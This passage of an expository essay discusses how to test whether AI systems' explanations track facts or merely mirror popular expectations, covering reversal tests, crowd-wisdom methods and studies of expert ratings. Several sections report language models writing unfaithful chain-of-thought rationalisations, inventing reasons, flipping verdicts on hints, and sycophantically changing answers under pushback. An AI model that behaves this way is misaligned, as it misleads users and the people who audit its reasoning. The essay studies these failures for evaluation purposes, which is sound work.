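$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Suppose 200 readers see a true finding and another 200 see it reversed. If 164 (82%) accept the true version and 156 (78%) accept the reversed one, the ratio of the acceptance rates is about 1.05. Someone who thought the finding had a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only 51% after learning that a reader accepted it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.16, and even 1.16 would raise the chance to only 54%. If just 20% had accepted the reversed version, the ratio would be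 4.1 and the chance would rise to 80%.

Multiplying the ratios for 100 readers who accepted the explanation would give almost 150, but multiplying them is valid only if the readers judge independently, which they don't if they rely on the same expectation.

As with predictions, the tester should score divergent cases separately. If 60% of readers accept that the day-care fine increased lateness and 85% accept that the fine reduced it, the ratio is 0.71, so acceptance is evidence against the claim.

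A low ratio shows that readers can't tell a true account from a false one, so their approval is no reason to trust the AI system. It doesn't by itself show that the system mirrors. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that generative AI makes low ratios common. Genuine results usually look convincing, so the ratio depends mainly on its denominator, the chance that a false result looks convincing too. Developers raise that chance by training models to produce what people find plausible.

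The main example is software that reconstructs what a person was looking at from a recording of brain activity. An image generator can produce a realistic picture even if the recording contributes almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the original picture out of 100. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how much the value of the same picture as evidence can depend on the test.

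Kamitani and Shirakawa also show that presenting the best of many attempts makes a convincing output weaker evidence that it is genuine. In their example, a genuine output convinces people 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so the ratio for a single attempt is 45. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one convincing false output is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. A tester who lets the system write 20 explanations of the true finding and keeps the best must do the same for the reversed finding. Otherwise the reversed explanations will be worse for reasons unrelated to the facts.

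Psychologists have run experiments like this with explanations written by people. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Wong (1995), in which participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each study, they saw either the actual result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation made the results seem more obvious.

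Munnich and colleagues found little sign of such an effect in experiments with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four studies without the results, with the results, or with the results and an explanation. The explanations didn't reliably make the results seem less surprising or more likely to hold up in a repeat study. But everyone had to explain a different possible result just before rating the results, which may have removed the bias. A tester should therefore ask readers whether they accept an explanation before asking them to think of alternatives.

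Telling readers the truth afterwards may not fully undo the effect of false findings on their beliefs. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which people explained data suggesting that risk-taking made firefighters better or worse at their job. The participants kept believing the conclusion even after they learned that the data were fake. Findings about medicines or other risks to the reader are therefore a poor choice for the test.

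### Randomizing a neural network

Machine-learning researchers applied the same reasoning to image recognition before language models became common. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks (the numbers that store what a network has learned) layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains how the network recognised a bird should change when the network can no longer recognise birds.

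Maps from some methods changed, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. These maps still showed the outline of the object, much as an edge detector would. A person might find such a map convincing because it highlights the parts a person would use to recognise a bird.

Adebayo and colleagues changed a fact about the network rather than about the bird, which was the right choice because a saliency map explains the network. If the explanation is about why parents came late, the tester has to change what happened at the day-care centre.

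### Testing the system

A reversal test can also examine the AI system directly. The tester gives it the same description of a study in three versions, each in a fresh conversation and several times over:

| Version | What the system reads about the day-care fine |
|---|---|
| True | Late pick-ups rose. Why? |
| Reversed | Late pick-ups fell. Why? |
| Withheld | What happened to late pick-ups, and why? |

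The tester then records whether the system objects to the result, how confident it is, and whether it explains the result as readily as its opposite. Someone who doesn't know which version is true should do the scoring.

The test should also count objections to true results, because a system that objects to 30% of reversed findings and 28% of true ones hardly distinguishes between them. The instructions should let the system answer that it can't tell, since it may invent a reason if it has to choose.

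Two studies of language models come close to this design, although neither reverses a finding. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) reversed the question instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

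One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and answered no again. In a longer run, it answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. In other pairs, models gave the same film different release dates, which made the same answer fit both questions.

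Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no. And it had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a low limit on reasoning length, had 0.04%, or two pairs. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

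More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it was allowed to reason for much longer. It made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer, for lack of information, when its reasoning was shorter.

Arcuschin and colleagues also considered whether reversing a question leads the model to recall different facts, from which it honestly reasons to a different answer. They think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, but they haven't ruled it out. All these models are now old, and the leaning was towards the word "yes" or "no", not towards a popular belief. The study is good evidence that a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it already favoured, but mirroring would also require that the answer came from what people expect.

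In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge which of two summaries of a document was better and explain the choice. They varied the labels attributing each summary to a language model or an older kind of program. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the labels were the main difference between them. The models judged the summaries with no labels, the assigned "true" labels, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and were then shown the "true" ones.

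With a simple prompt, swapping the labels barely moved the judges' verdicts towards the summary that the swapped labels favoured. But when the judges then saw the "true" labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, depending on the model. In a stricter procedure, the judge had to write notes with quotations from the texts and, once the notes were locked, score the summaries only from them. This reduced the share of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%.

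A good judge should ignore such labels, but a good explainer should respond when a finding is reversed. Tracking the facts requires both, since a system that changes its explanation at every hint fails to follow them, as does one that never changes it. The study has no confidence intervals, and its design can't show why the judges changed their minds, because none of the five conditions asked for a second verdict without changing the labels. Some judges may have taken the correction as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

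### Compliance

The same problem affects the reversal test. A model given the prompt "Late pick-ups fell. Why?" may explain the fall because the prompt states it, even though the model has learned that they rose. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a question that states a result is partly an instruction to accept it. Even a remark that some analysts saw no effect lowered accuracy in He's test of policy findings. So a fluent explanation of a reversed finding doesn't prove mirroring.

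*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) draws a similar distinction between compliance and a failure of knowledge. It presents models with invented experts and concepts, such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. Its developers checked that these don't exist but did not grade them by difficulty. A tester who reverses findings should grade the reversals, because a model may object only to the most far-fetched ones.

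The withheld version separates compliance from mirroring, because it contains no stated result to comply with. In the day-care case, where most people expect lateness to fall, four kinds of system would respond like this:

| System | Result withheld | Told that lateness rose (true) | Told that lateness fell (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks and objects | Predicts a rise | Explains it | Objects |
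| Tracks but complies | Predicts a rise | Explains it | Explains it |
| Mirrors and objects | Predicts a fall | Objects | Explains it |
| Mirrors and complies | Predicts a fall | Explains it | Explains it |

The two compliant systems give different responses only when the question withholds the result, and only on a divergent case like this one.

Suppose a tester gives the system reversed results for 40 divergent findings. The system objects to 4 and readily explains the other 36, which looks like mirroring in 90% of cases. But when the tester withholds the results, the system predicts the true direction for 30 findings, including the 4 it objected to. So in 26 of the 36 cases, it explained a result that contradicted its own prediction, which suggests compliance. Only the other 10 are consistent with mirroring. Compliance is still a fault, but it needs a different remedy, such as training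 the system to question what it reads.

Those 10 cases may not be mirroring either. A system that has no information about a particular study may reasonably predict what usually happens. The tester can address this by supplying the study's records without stating the result. In one version, late pick-ups at the centres with a fine rise from 8.0 a week to 16.4, as they did in Haifa, and in the other they fall from 16.4 to 8.0. The place and other details should be new, so that the system can't answer from memory. If it reports that the fine reduced lateness in both versions, it isn't tracking the records, and it can't be repeating a conclusion it was given.

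A system might also misread a table because it is bad at reading tables. To check this, the tester can present the same numbers as the effect of an unnamed treatment on an unnamed outcome. If the system reads them correctly in that form but wrongly reports a fall when the treatment is a fine, the error probably comes from an assumption about what fines do.

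## Looking for informed dissent

Even when a tester can't observe the outcome, someone may already know that the common expectation is wrong. Suppose 95 out of 100 people predict that a day-care fine will reduce late pick-ups by 4 a week. The other five, teachers who have worked at a centre with such a fine, predict a rise of 6. The average prediction is a fall of 3.5, close to the 4 it would be without the teachers. Anyone who looks only at the average will miss the teachers' disagreement, and an AI system trained to please most of the 100 people will predict a fall.

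The teachers' disagreement alone doesn't show that they are right. Five people who answered at random, or who like to contradict others, could have produced the same average, so the tester has to find out why the teachers disagree.

### Checking a dissenter

A dissenter who says only that "fines never work" gives the tester little to check. A teacher might instead say that parents who used to apologise for being late will stop apologising, and that the regular latecomers will arrive later. The tester could confirm or refute both predictions in a few weeks at a centre. The six-field card that makes an AI system's explanation testable works just as well for a person's.

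The tester can also look at the dissenter's record, but should score divergent cases separately, as with an AI system. If the tester picked the person for a good record on divergent cases, that record can be luck. If 200 people guess at random on ten cases with two possible outcomes each, about two will get nine or more right. The tester should therefore test the apparent experts again on new cases.

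Luck is also a problem when the dissenters are AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes from this that the models collectively know the answers. But on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. In the same study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is a better sign of shared bias.

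Finally, the tester should ask what the dissenters saw that other people didn't, and whether they would have seen something else if the common view were true. A teacher who kept attendance records before and after the fine passes this check. Someone who read a blog post about the Haifa study has real evidence too, but every other reader of the post has the same evidence. Five teachers from one centre likewise provide only one observation between them.

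These checks take time, and most people have no track record on divergent cases. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) and *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* instead describe looking for experts by asking people to predict what others will say. This works because people who know something unusual often know that it's unusual.

### The surprisingly popular answer

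The best-known method of this kind comes from Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. It picks out the *surprisingly popular answer*, which is the answer that more people give than people on average predicted. For a yes-or-no question, it has four steps:

1. Ask each person for their own answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will answer yes.
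3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose yes if more people said yes than the average prediction, and no if fewer did.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Since both groups predicted many yes votes, the average predicted share of yes votes was higher than the actual share, and the method gave the correct answer, no. When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people also said yes, but this time yes was more popular than predicted, so the method kept it.

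Prelec and colleagues explain the idea by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. The coin comes up "yes" 60% of the time in the actual world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90% of the time in a possible world where it is. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say "yes". The actual share is 60%, lower than they predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer even though most people say "yes" in both worlds.

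We can work out the predictions if people start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards yes gives a 60% chance to the world where Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts that 78% will vote yes. Someone who leans towards no gives that world only a 20% chance, and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 73%, well above the actual 60%.

### What the theorem guarantees

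Prelec and colleagues prove that, unless everyone votes for the correct answer, people will on average underestimate how many votes it gets. Each person's prediction for the correct answer is

$$\text{predicted share} = p\,V_{\text{actual}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

Here $V_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of people who vote for the correct answer, $V_{\text{other}}$ is the share who would vote for the same answer if it were false, and $p$ is the probability that this person assigns to the actual world. People are more likely to have evidence for an answer when it is true, so $V_{\text{other}}$ is smaller than $V_{\text{actual}}$, and a mixture of the two can't be larger than $V_{\text{actual}}$. In the coin example, the correct answer is no, the two shares are 40% and 10%, and the average prediction is 27%.

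The proof assumes a very large number of people who reason perfectly, receive their evidence independently, and know how the votes would split in each world. Real people don't meet these conditions, but some departures are harmless. If everyone ignored the world they thought less likely, the average prediction for no in the coin example would be 22%, still below 40%. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon raises a bigger problem, which is that people may have no idea what others think and predict an even split. The method then chooses the majority answer.

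When a question has more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated formula. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) argues that the method is valid only for a narrow range of ways information can be spread among people.

A simpler approach would be to give more weight to confident people. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with perfect reasoners. They give two imaginary cases, in which the numbers follow from Bayes' rule and don't come from their surveys:

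| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. Whether 67% is a high or low share depends on how many people would have said yes in the other world. The tester can't observe that world, but people's predictions contain information about it.

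### The original results

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups each answered 50 questions about state capitals, one group answered 80 general knowledge questions, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and two groups each estimated the prices of 90 works of art. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where people had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

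The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Each capital question was whether a state's largest city is its capital. These questions suited the method unusually well because people who know the right city can easily guess why others will get it wrong. On the general knowledge quiz, people had little idea how others would answer. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies, so the method could rarely produce an answer different from the majority's.

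A day-care fine is more like a state capital in this respect. A teacher who has seen a fine backfire probably remembers expecting it to work, and can guess that most people still expect fines to work.

### Professionals with the same bias as everyone else

Of these tests, the art study comes closest to the problem of shared bias, because it compared two different audiences that were biased in the same direction. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students who had never taken an art course judged the same 90 twentieth-century works. They placed each work in one of four price ranges and predicted how many people in each group would price it above $30,000.

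Fourteen professionals could distinguish cheaper from more expensive works to a statistically significant degree, compared with only five students. Both groups still strongly favored the two lower price ranges in their guesses. This is reasonable for an individual, since expensive works are rare and a low guess about an unfamiliar work is usually right. But a vote counts this shared background knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time.

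The surprisingly popular method removed this bias. It classed a work as expensive if about 25% of the professionals did, instead of requiring half. Agreement between students and professionals would have been poor evidence that the low prices were right, and adding more professionals to a majority vote would have made the result worse.

### Later tests

The evidence is much weaker for predictions of future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, registered three studies in advance. They compared the method with a majority vote and with the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight:

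| Events | Group | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| 216 American football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| 110 US elections | All online workers | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| 110 US elections | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 66% | 67% | 68% |

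The method did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown some knowledge, but the gains were only 2.5 to 6.5 correct predictions (a tie counts as half). Chance could easily explain them, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method predicted 72% of the elections, against 77% for a majority vote. This is a reason to check what dissenters know rather than rely on their own estimate.

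An earlier football study seemed more favourable until another researcher pointed out errors in its analysis. In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi lowered the method's score from 174 to 170 of 256 games, slightly below a majority vote. In one game, the method wrongly overruled the majority because of a small gap. Only 22% of participants thought the Cleveland Browns would beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but participants had predicted, on average, that 20% would think so, and the method therefore chose the Browns. Even with 100 participants, a share of 22% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points means very little. A tester should set a minimum gap before looking at the answers.

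The failure in sports may have more to do with the questions than with the method. Somebody knows the capital of Pennsylvania, but the result of a football game depends partly on things nobody knows beforehand.

### When nobody knows, and when the minority is wrong

If nobody in the sample has the missing evidence, no way of combining their answers can supply it. In *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagines that Australia's parliament secretly moves the capital to Melbourne. The few people who already thought Melbourne was the capital are now right, but there are no more of them than before. The votes split the same way whether or not the capital has moved, so they contain no information about which city it is.

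Something like this may have been true of day-care fines before the Haifa study, when researchers on punishment seem not to have considered that a penalty could backfire. A tester who used this method on them in 1997 would probably have concluded that fines work. A teacher at a centre with fines might have known better, but the tester would have had to think of asking teachers there.

The method can also choose a wrong answer because the people who give it know they are a minority. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of asking whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 5% of people say yes and expect 10% to agree, while the other 95% can hardly imagine anyone believing it and predict 1%. The average prediction is 1.45%, so yes is more than three times as popular as predicted.

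Armstrong replied that a fringe belief won't be surprisingly popular if most people have heard of it. If the 95% had predicted that 6% would say yes, the average prediction would have been 6.2%, and the method would have chosen no. The result therefore depends on whether the majority knows how common the fringe view is, which has nothing to do with whether homeopathy works. Prelec accepts the general point, saying in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that "minorities can be wildly off-bat," but he adds that people with more knowledge often know that others don't share it.

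A surprisingly popular answer is therefore a good reason to talk to the people who gave it. Unlike the vote shares, their reasons, predictions and evidence can distinguish the teacher from the believer in homeopathy.

### Crowds of language models

Applying the method to a group of language models would be cheaper, but so far this hasn't worked well. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected repeated answers from five open models on four sets of questions. Neither the surprisingly popular method nor four other ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to get it wrong, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of models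 rarely contain one. The models they tested were much weaker than the best of 2026, so stronger or more varied models might do better.

Two other studies support this. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items, and the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. However, they used how often the models agreed to infer what each would expect the others to answer, rather than asking the models for predictions.

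A related idea does reduce sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each question many times and predict how its other attempts would turn out. They trained it with a reward for answers that were more common than predicted. After training, the model changed its answer 4% of the time when a user pushed back, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. No one had to supply the correct answers. But Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the reward favours what the model already believes. It can therefore reduce tailoring without reducing shared bias, and it would teach a model that believes fines always work to say so more firmly.

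### Experts' folk intuitions

Testers often look for informed dissent among experts, but experts can keep the intuitions they had before their training. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested this in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013). They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false. Some wrongly explained natural phenomena by their purpose. One group had about three seconds for each explanation, and the other had no time limit.

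The hurried scientists accepted more of the false purpose-based explanations. They still did well on the control items, so they weren't just misreading the sentences. Scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than the general public, but about as many as humanities scholars, which suggests that long education, not science in particular, accounts for the difference.

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill had found a similar effect in *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009). Biology professors were slower to classify plants as living things than to classify animals, a difficulty also found in young children.

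Both studies suggest that an expert's quick approval of an AI system's explanation may reflect the same intuition as everyone else's, though neither shows that scientists make these mistakes in their work, where they have time to think. A tester who pays experts to rate a hundred explanations in an hour will get a lot of quick approval. Asking experts to rate fewer, and to state what evidence would count against each, makes better use of what they know.

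### When a consensus is based on knowledge

If even experts can share a bias, an outsider needs some way to decide when their agreement is worth trusting. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), argues that agreement indicates knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. People may also agree because they share a bias or have a common enemy. Miller gives three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation:

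- *Social calibration*: the people who agree use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: the claim seems to rest on several kinds of evidence from different methods.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests.

Comparing audiences checks only the last of these. The belief that a day-care fine will reduce lateness meets that condition, because parents, economists and teachers all hold it. But the evidence behind it isn't varied, since most people who hold it have never looked at attendance records and are applying the same rule about penalties. Different methods can also share a flaw. A survey, an interview study and an economic model would all support the fine if each depended on what people expect to do when fined.

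Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) explains why such an assumption is hard to notice. She argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that a community stops noticing the assumptions all its members share. People who don't share them are the most likely to point them out. For Longino, a community's agreement therefore deserves trust only if the community has public forums for criticism, changes in response to it, applies standards that everyone can see, and gives qualified people a fair hearing whatever their status.

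Miriam Solomon goes further in *Social Empiricism* (2001), arguing that science shouldn't aim for consensus at all. In her view, agreement is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes, meaning that it explains or predicts everything its competitors do. Until then, some scientists should keep working on the competing theories, or those theories' successes will be lost. One of her examples is continental drift, which most American geologists rejected for decades, although it could explain why the same fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic.

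The dispute is partly about who needs the answer. Miller writes for outsiders, who can't assess the evidence themselves and must decide whether to defer. Solomon's test requires comparing what the theories have achieved, which an outsider usually can't do. A tester who audits explanations is somewhere between an outsider and an expert, and can often apply Solomon's test on a small scale by looking for a result that the dissenters can explain and the majority can't, such as the rise in lateness at Haifa.

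### Manufactured dissent

Always taking dissent seriously is a policy that is easy to exploit. From the 1950s on, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity designed to make the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain (Oreskes and Conway, *Merchants of Doubt*, 2010). A 1969 internal memo stated the aim: "Doubt is our product." Such a campaign can also make the surprisingly popular method give the wrong answer, because it creates a minority who know that most people disagree with them.

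Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent is harmful if four conditions all hold: the dissenting research breaks established standards, wrongly rejecting the accepted view would do serious harm, the research protects producers from the risk of error at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall mostly on different people. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that such criteria don't reliably identify harmful dissent, and that attempts to suppress it can also silence legitimate dissent. They would rather address why the public distrusts scientists.

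A tester has an easier task than a government or a journal, because the tester doesn't have to silence anyone. The tester only has to decide how much weight to give an objection, and can ask whether the dissenters would have said the same thing if the facts were different. The cigarette companies clearly fail this test, because their internal documents show that their own researchers had accepted evidence of harm while the companies kept denying it in public.

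Documents like these usually come out too late to be useful, but there are other signs. Informed dissenters can normally explain how they reached their view and name a result that would change it, and they respond to published criticism instead of repeating their original objection. If forty teachers write that fines don't work and their letters share whole sentences from a lobby group's website, the tester should count the letters as one source and check that source. Payment from an interested party is a reason to examine a dissenter's evidence more closely, but it doesn't refute that evidence. A company that sells software for collecting day-care fines might still have the best attendance records.

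### Rewarding agreement

In *Surprising Popularity* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson warns that paying people according to one another's answers can keep informed dissenters quiet. If a few people know from the detailed legal history that the usual records give the wrong capital city, they will still earn more by giving the usual answer. Hanson suggests making it harder for people to coordinate, for example by questioning them separately, at random times and in unfamiliar wording.

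Community Notes may have produced this problem on a large scale. It publishes a note when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In September 2022, it began to score its contributors by how often their ratings matched a note's final status, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the system's public data to compare the months before and after the change.

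The share of raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the middle on average. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

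We would expect this pattern if people in the minority had started to rate notes as they thought the majority would. But the study is observational, and during the same period Elon Musk bought the company in October, the midterm elections took place in November, and the system loosened its definition of a helpful note. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could even be good news, if people had begun to judge notes more on their merits. The shift among the minority is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that rewarding agreement discourages dissent.

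Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent, whether or not they agree with the majority. In their test, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. This weighting would protect someone who regularly disagrees along the viewpoint scale, because the model can predict that person's ratings. It may not protect a teacher who rates like everyone else except on notes about fines. The model would treat her ratings of those notes as noise and give her less weight, while raters who share the common error about fines would look reliable.

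## Comparing explanations with evidence that people have not rated

If most raters wrongly believe that fines reduce lateness, they will outvote a teacher who knows better, but their ratings won't change the attendance records. Those records are *unrated evidence*, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of plausibility. A tester can compare an AI system's explanation with such evidence instead of relying on raters who may share the system's bias.

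### How much judgement enters

People's judgement affects nearly all evidence, but some kinds contain much less of it than others:

| Kind of evidence | What determines the result | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program that checks every step | Choosing the definitions and stating the theorem |
| Executed code | What happens when a computer runs it | Choosing the task, the data and the score |
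| Instrument reading | A physical device | Choosing the device and deciding what its reading means |
| Recorded outcome | An event that someone logs | Defining the event and recording it accurately |
| Expert-labelled data | An expert's opinion of each case | Every label |
| Approval ratings | How good an explanation seems to the rater | Every rating, often with no evidence to hand |

The order is approximate. A doctor who labels a scan after reading the biopsy report is mostly passing on the biopsy result, so that label is better evidence than its place in the table suggests. A door sensor at a day-care centre that can't tell a parent from a delivery driver provides worse evidence than a careful assistant taking notes.

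For most questions about people, the top rows of the table are empty. We can't prove how parents in Haifa respond to a fine with a theorem, so the best evidence is a record of what they did. Even that record depends on people. Somebody had to decide that the fine would start at ten minutes late, and Rubinstein complained that nobody had checked what the assistants wrote down.

A tester should find out where a benchmark's answer key came from. If experts wrote the key from general knowledge, a system that scores 95% agrees with the experts, including on anything they all get wrong. If the key comes from the results of trials, the same score is much better evidence of tracking.

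### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well expert ratings of an idea hold up once someone has tried it. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored proposals for research on language models, some written by experts and others by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers preferred the agent's ideas.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, which the team assigned at random within the topics they had chosen. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received one of the agent's. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a paper of at least four pages. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. All scores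 are from 1 to 10, and the changes in the table use unrounded scores:

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

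The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead on each measure and ended behind, but with only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance. The deficit is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but the four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent, so it's better to analyze the results by project. The study therefore doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better, only that the AI ideas lost their lead.

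The later scores were still ratings, but the later reviewers had results to read. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Nearly all the later reviewers discussed how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first reviewers had overlooked. A test without reviewers would have to compare the improvement predicted in each proposal with the improvement measured in the experiment.

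Some of the experimental results also contained ratings. Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate a model's output, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. In one project, a language model judged the output, and a reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the output had improved. The main finding held when Si and colleagues left out all six projects.

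Reviewers may be harder on finished papers than on proposals, which would explain why the experts' overall scores fell as well. But that would affect both groups, so it can't easily explain why scores for the AI ideas fell further. The researchers working on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. This could have hurt their results, although reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. The agent's model is now old, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the drop may be larger or smaller with newer systems or in other fields.

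The first round of reviews matters most for a tester. As a group, the expert reviewers expected the AI ideas to do better than they did in the experiments, so recruiting more reviewers of the same kind would not have helped.

A polished proposal can also look better than one that somebody has made to work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, in which a judge compared the version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. Given only the final text, the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature didn't prevent this. Nobody tried the rewrites, so we can't call all ten choices mistakes, but the judge had no evidence that any of the rewrites worked.

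### The unit distance conjecture

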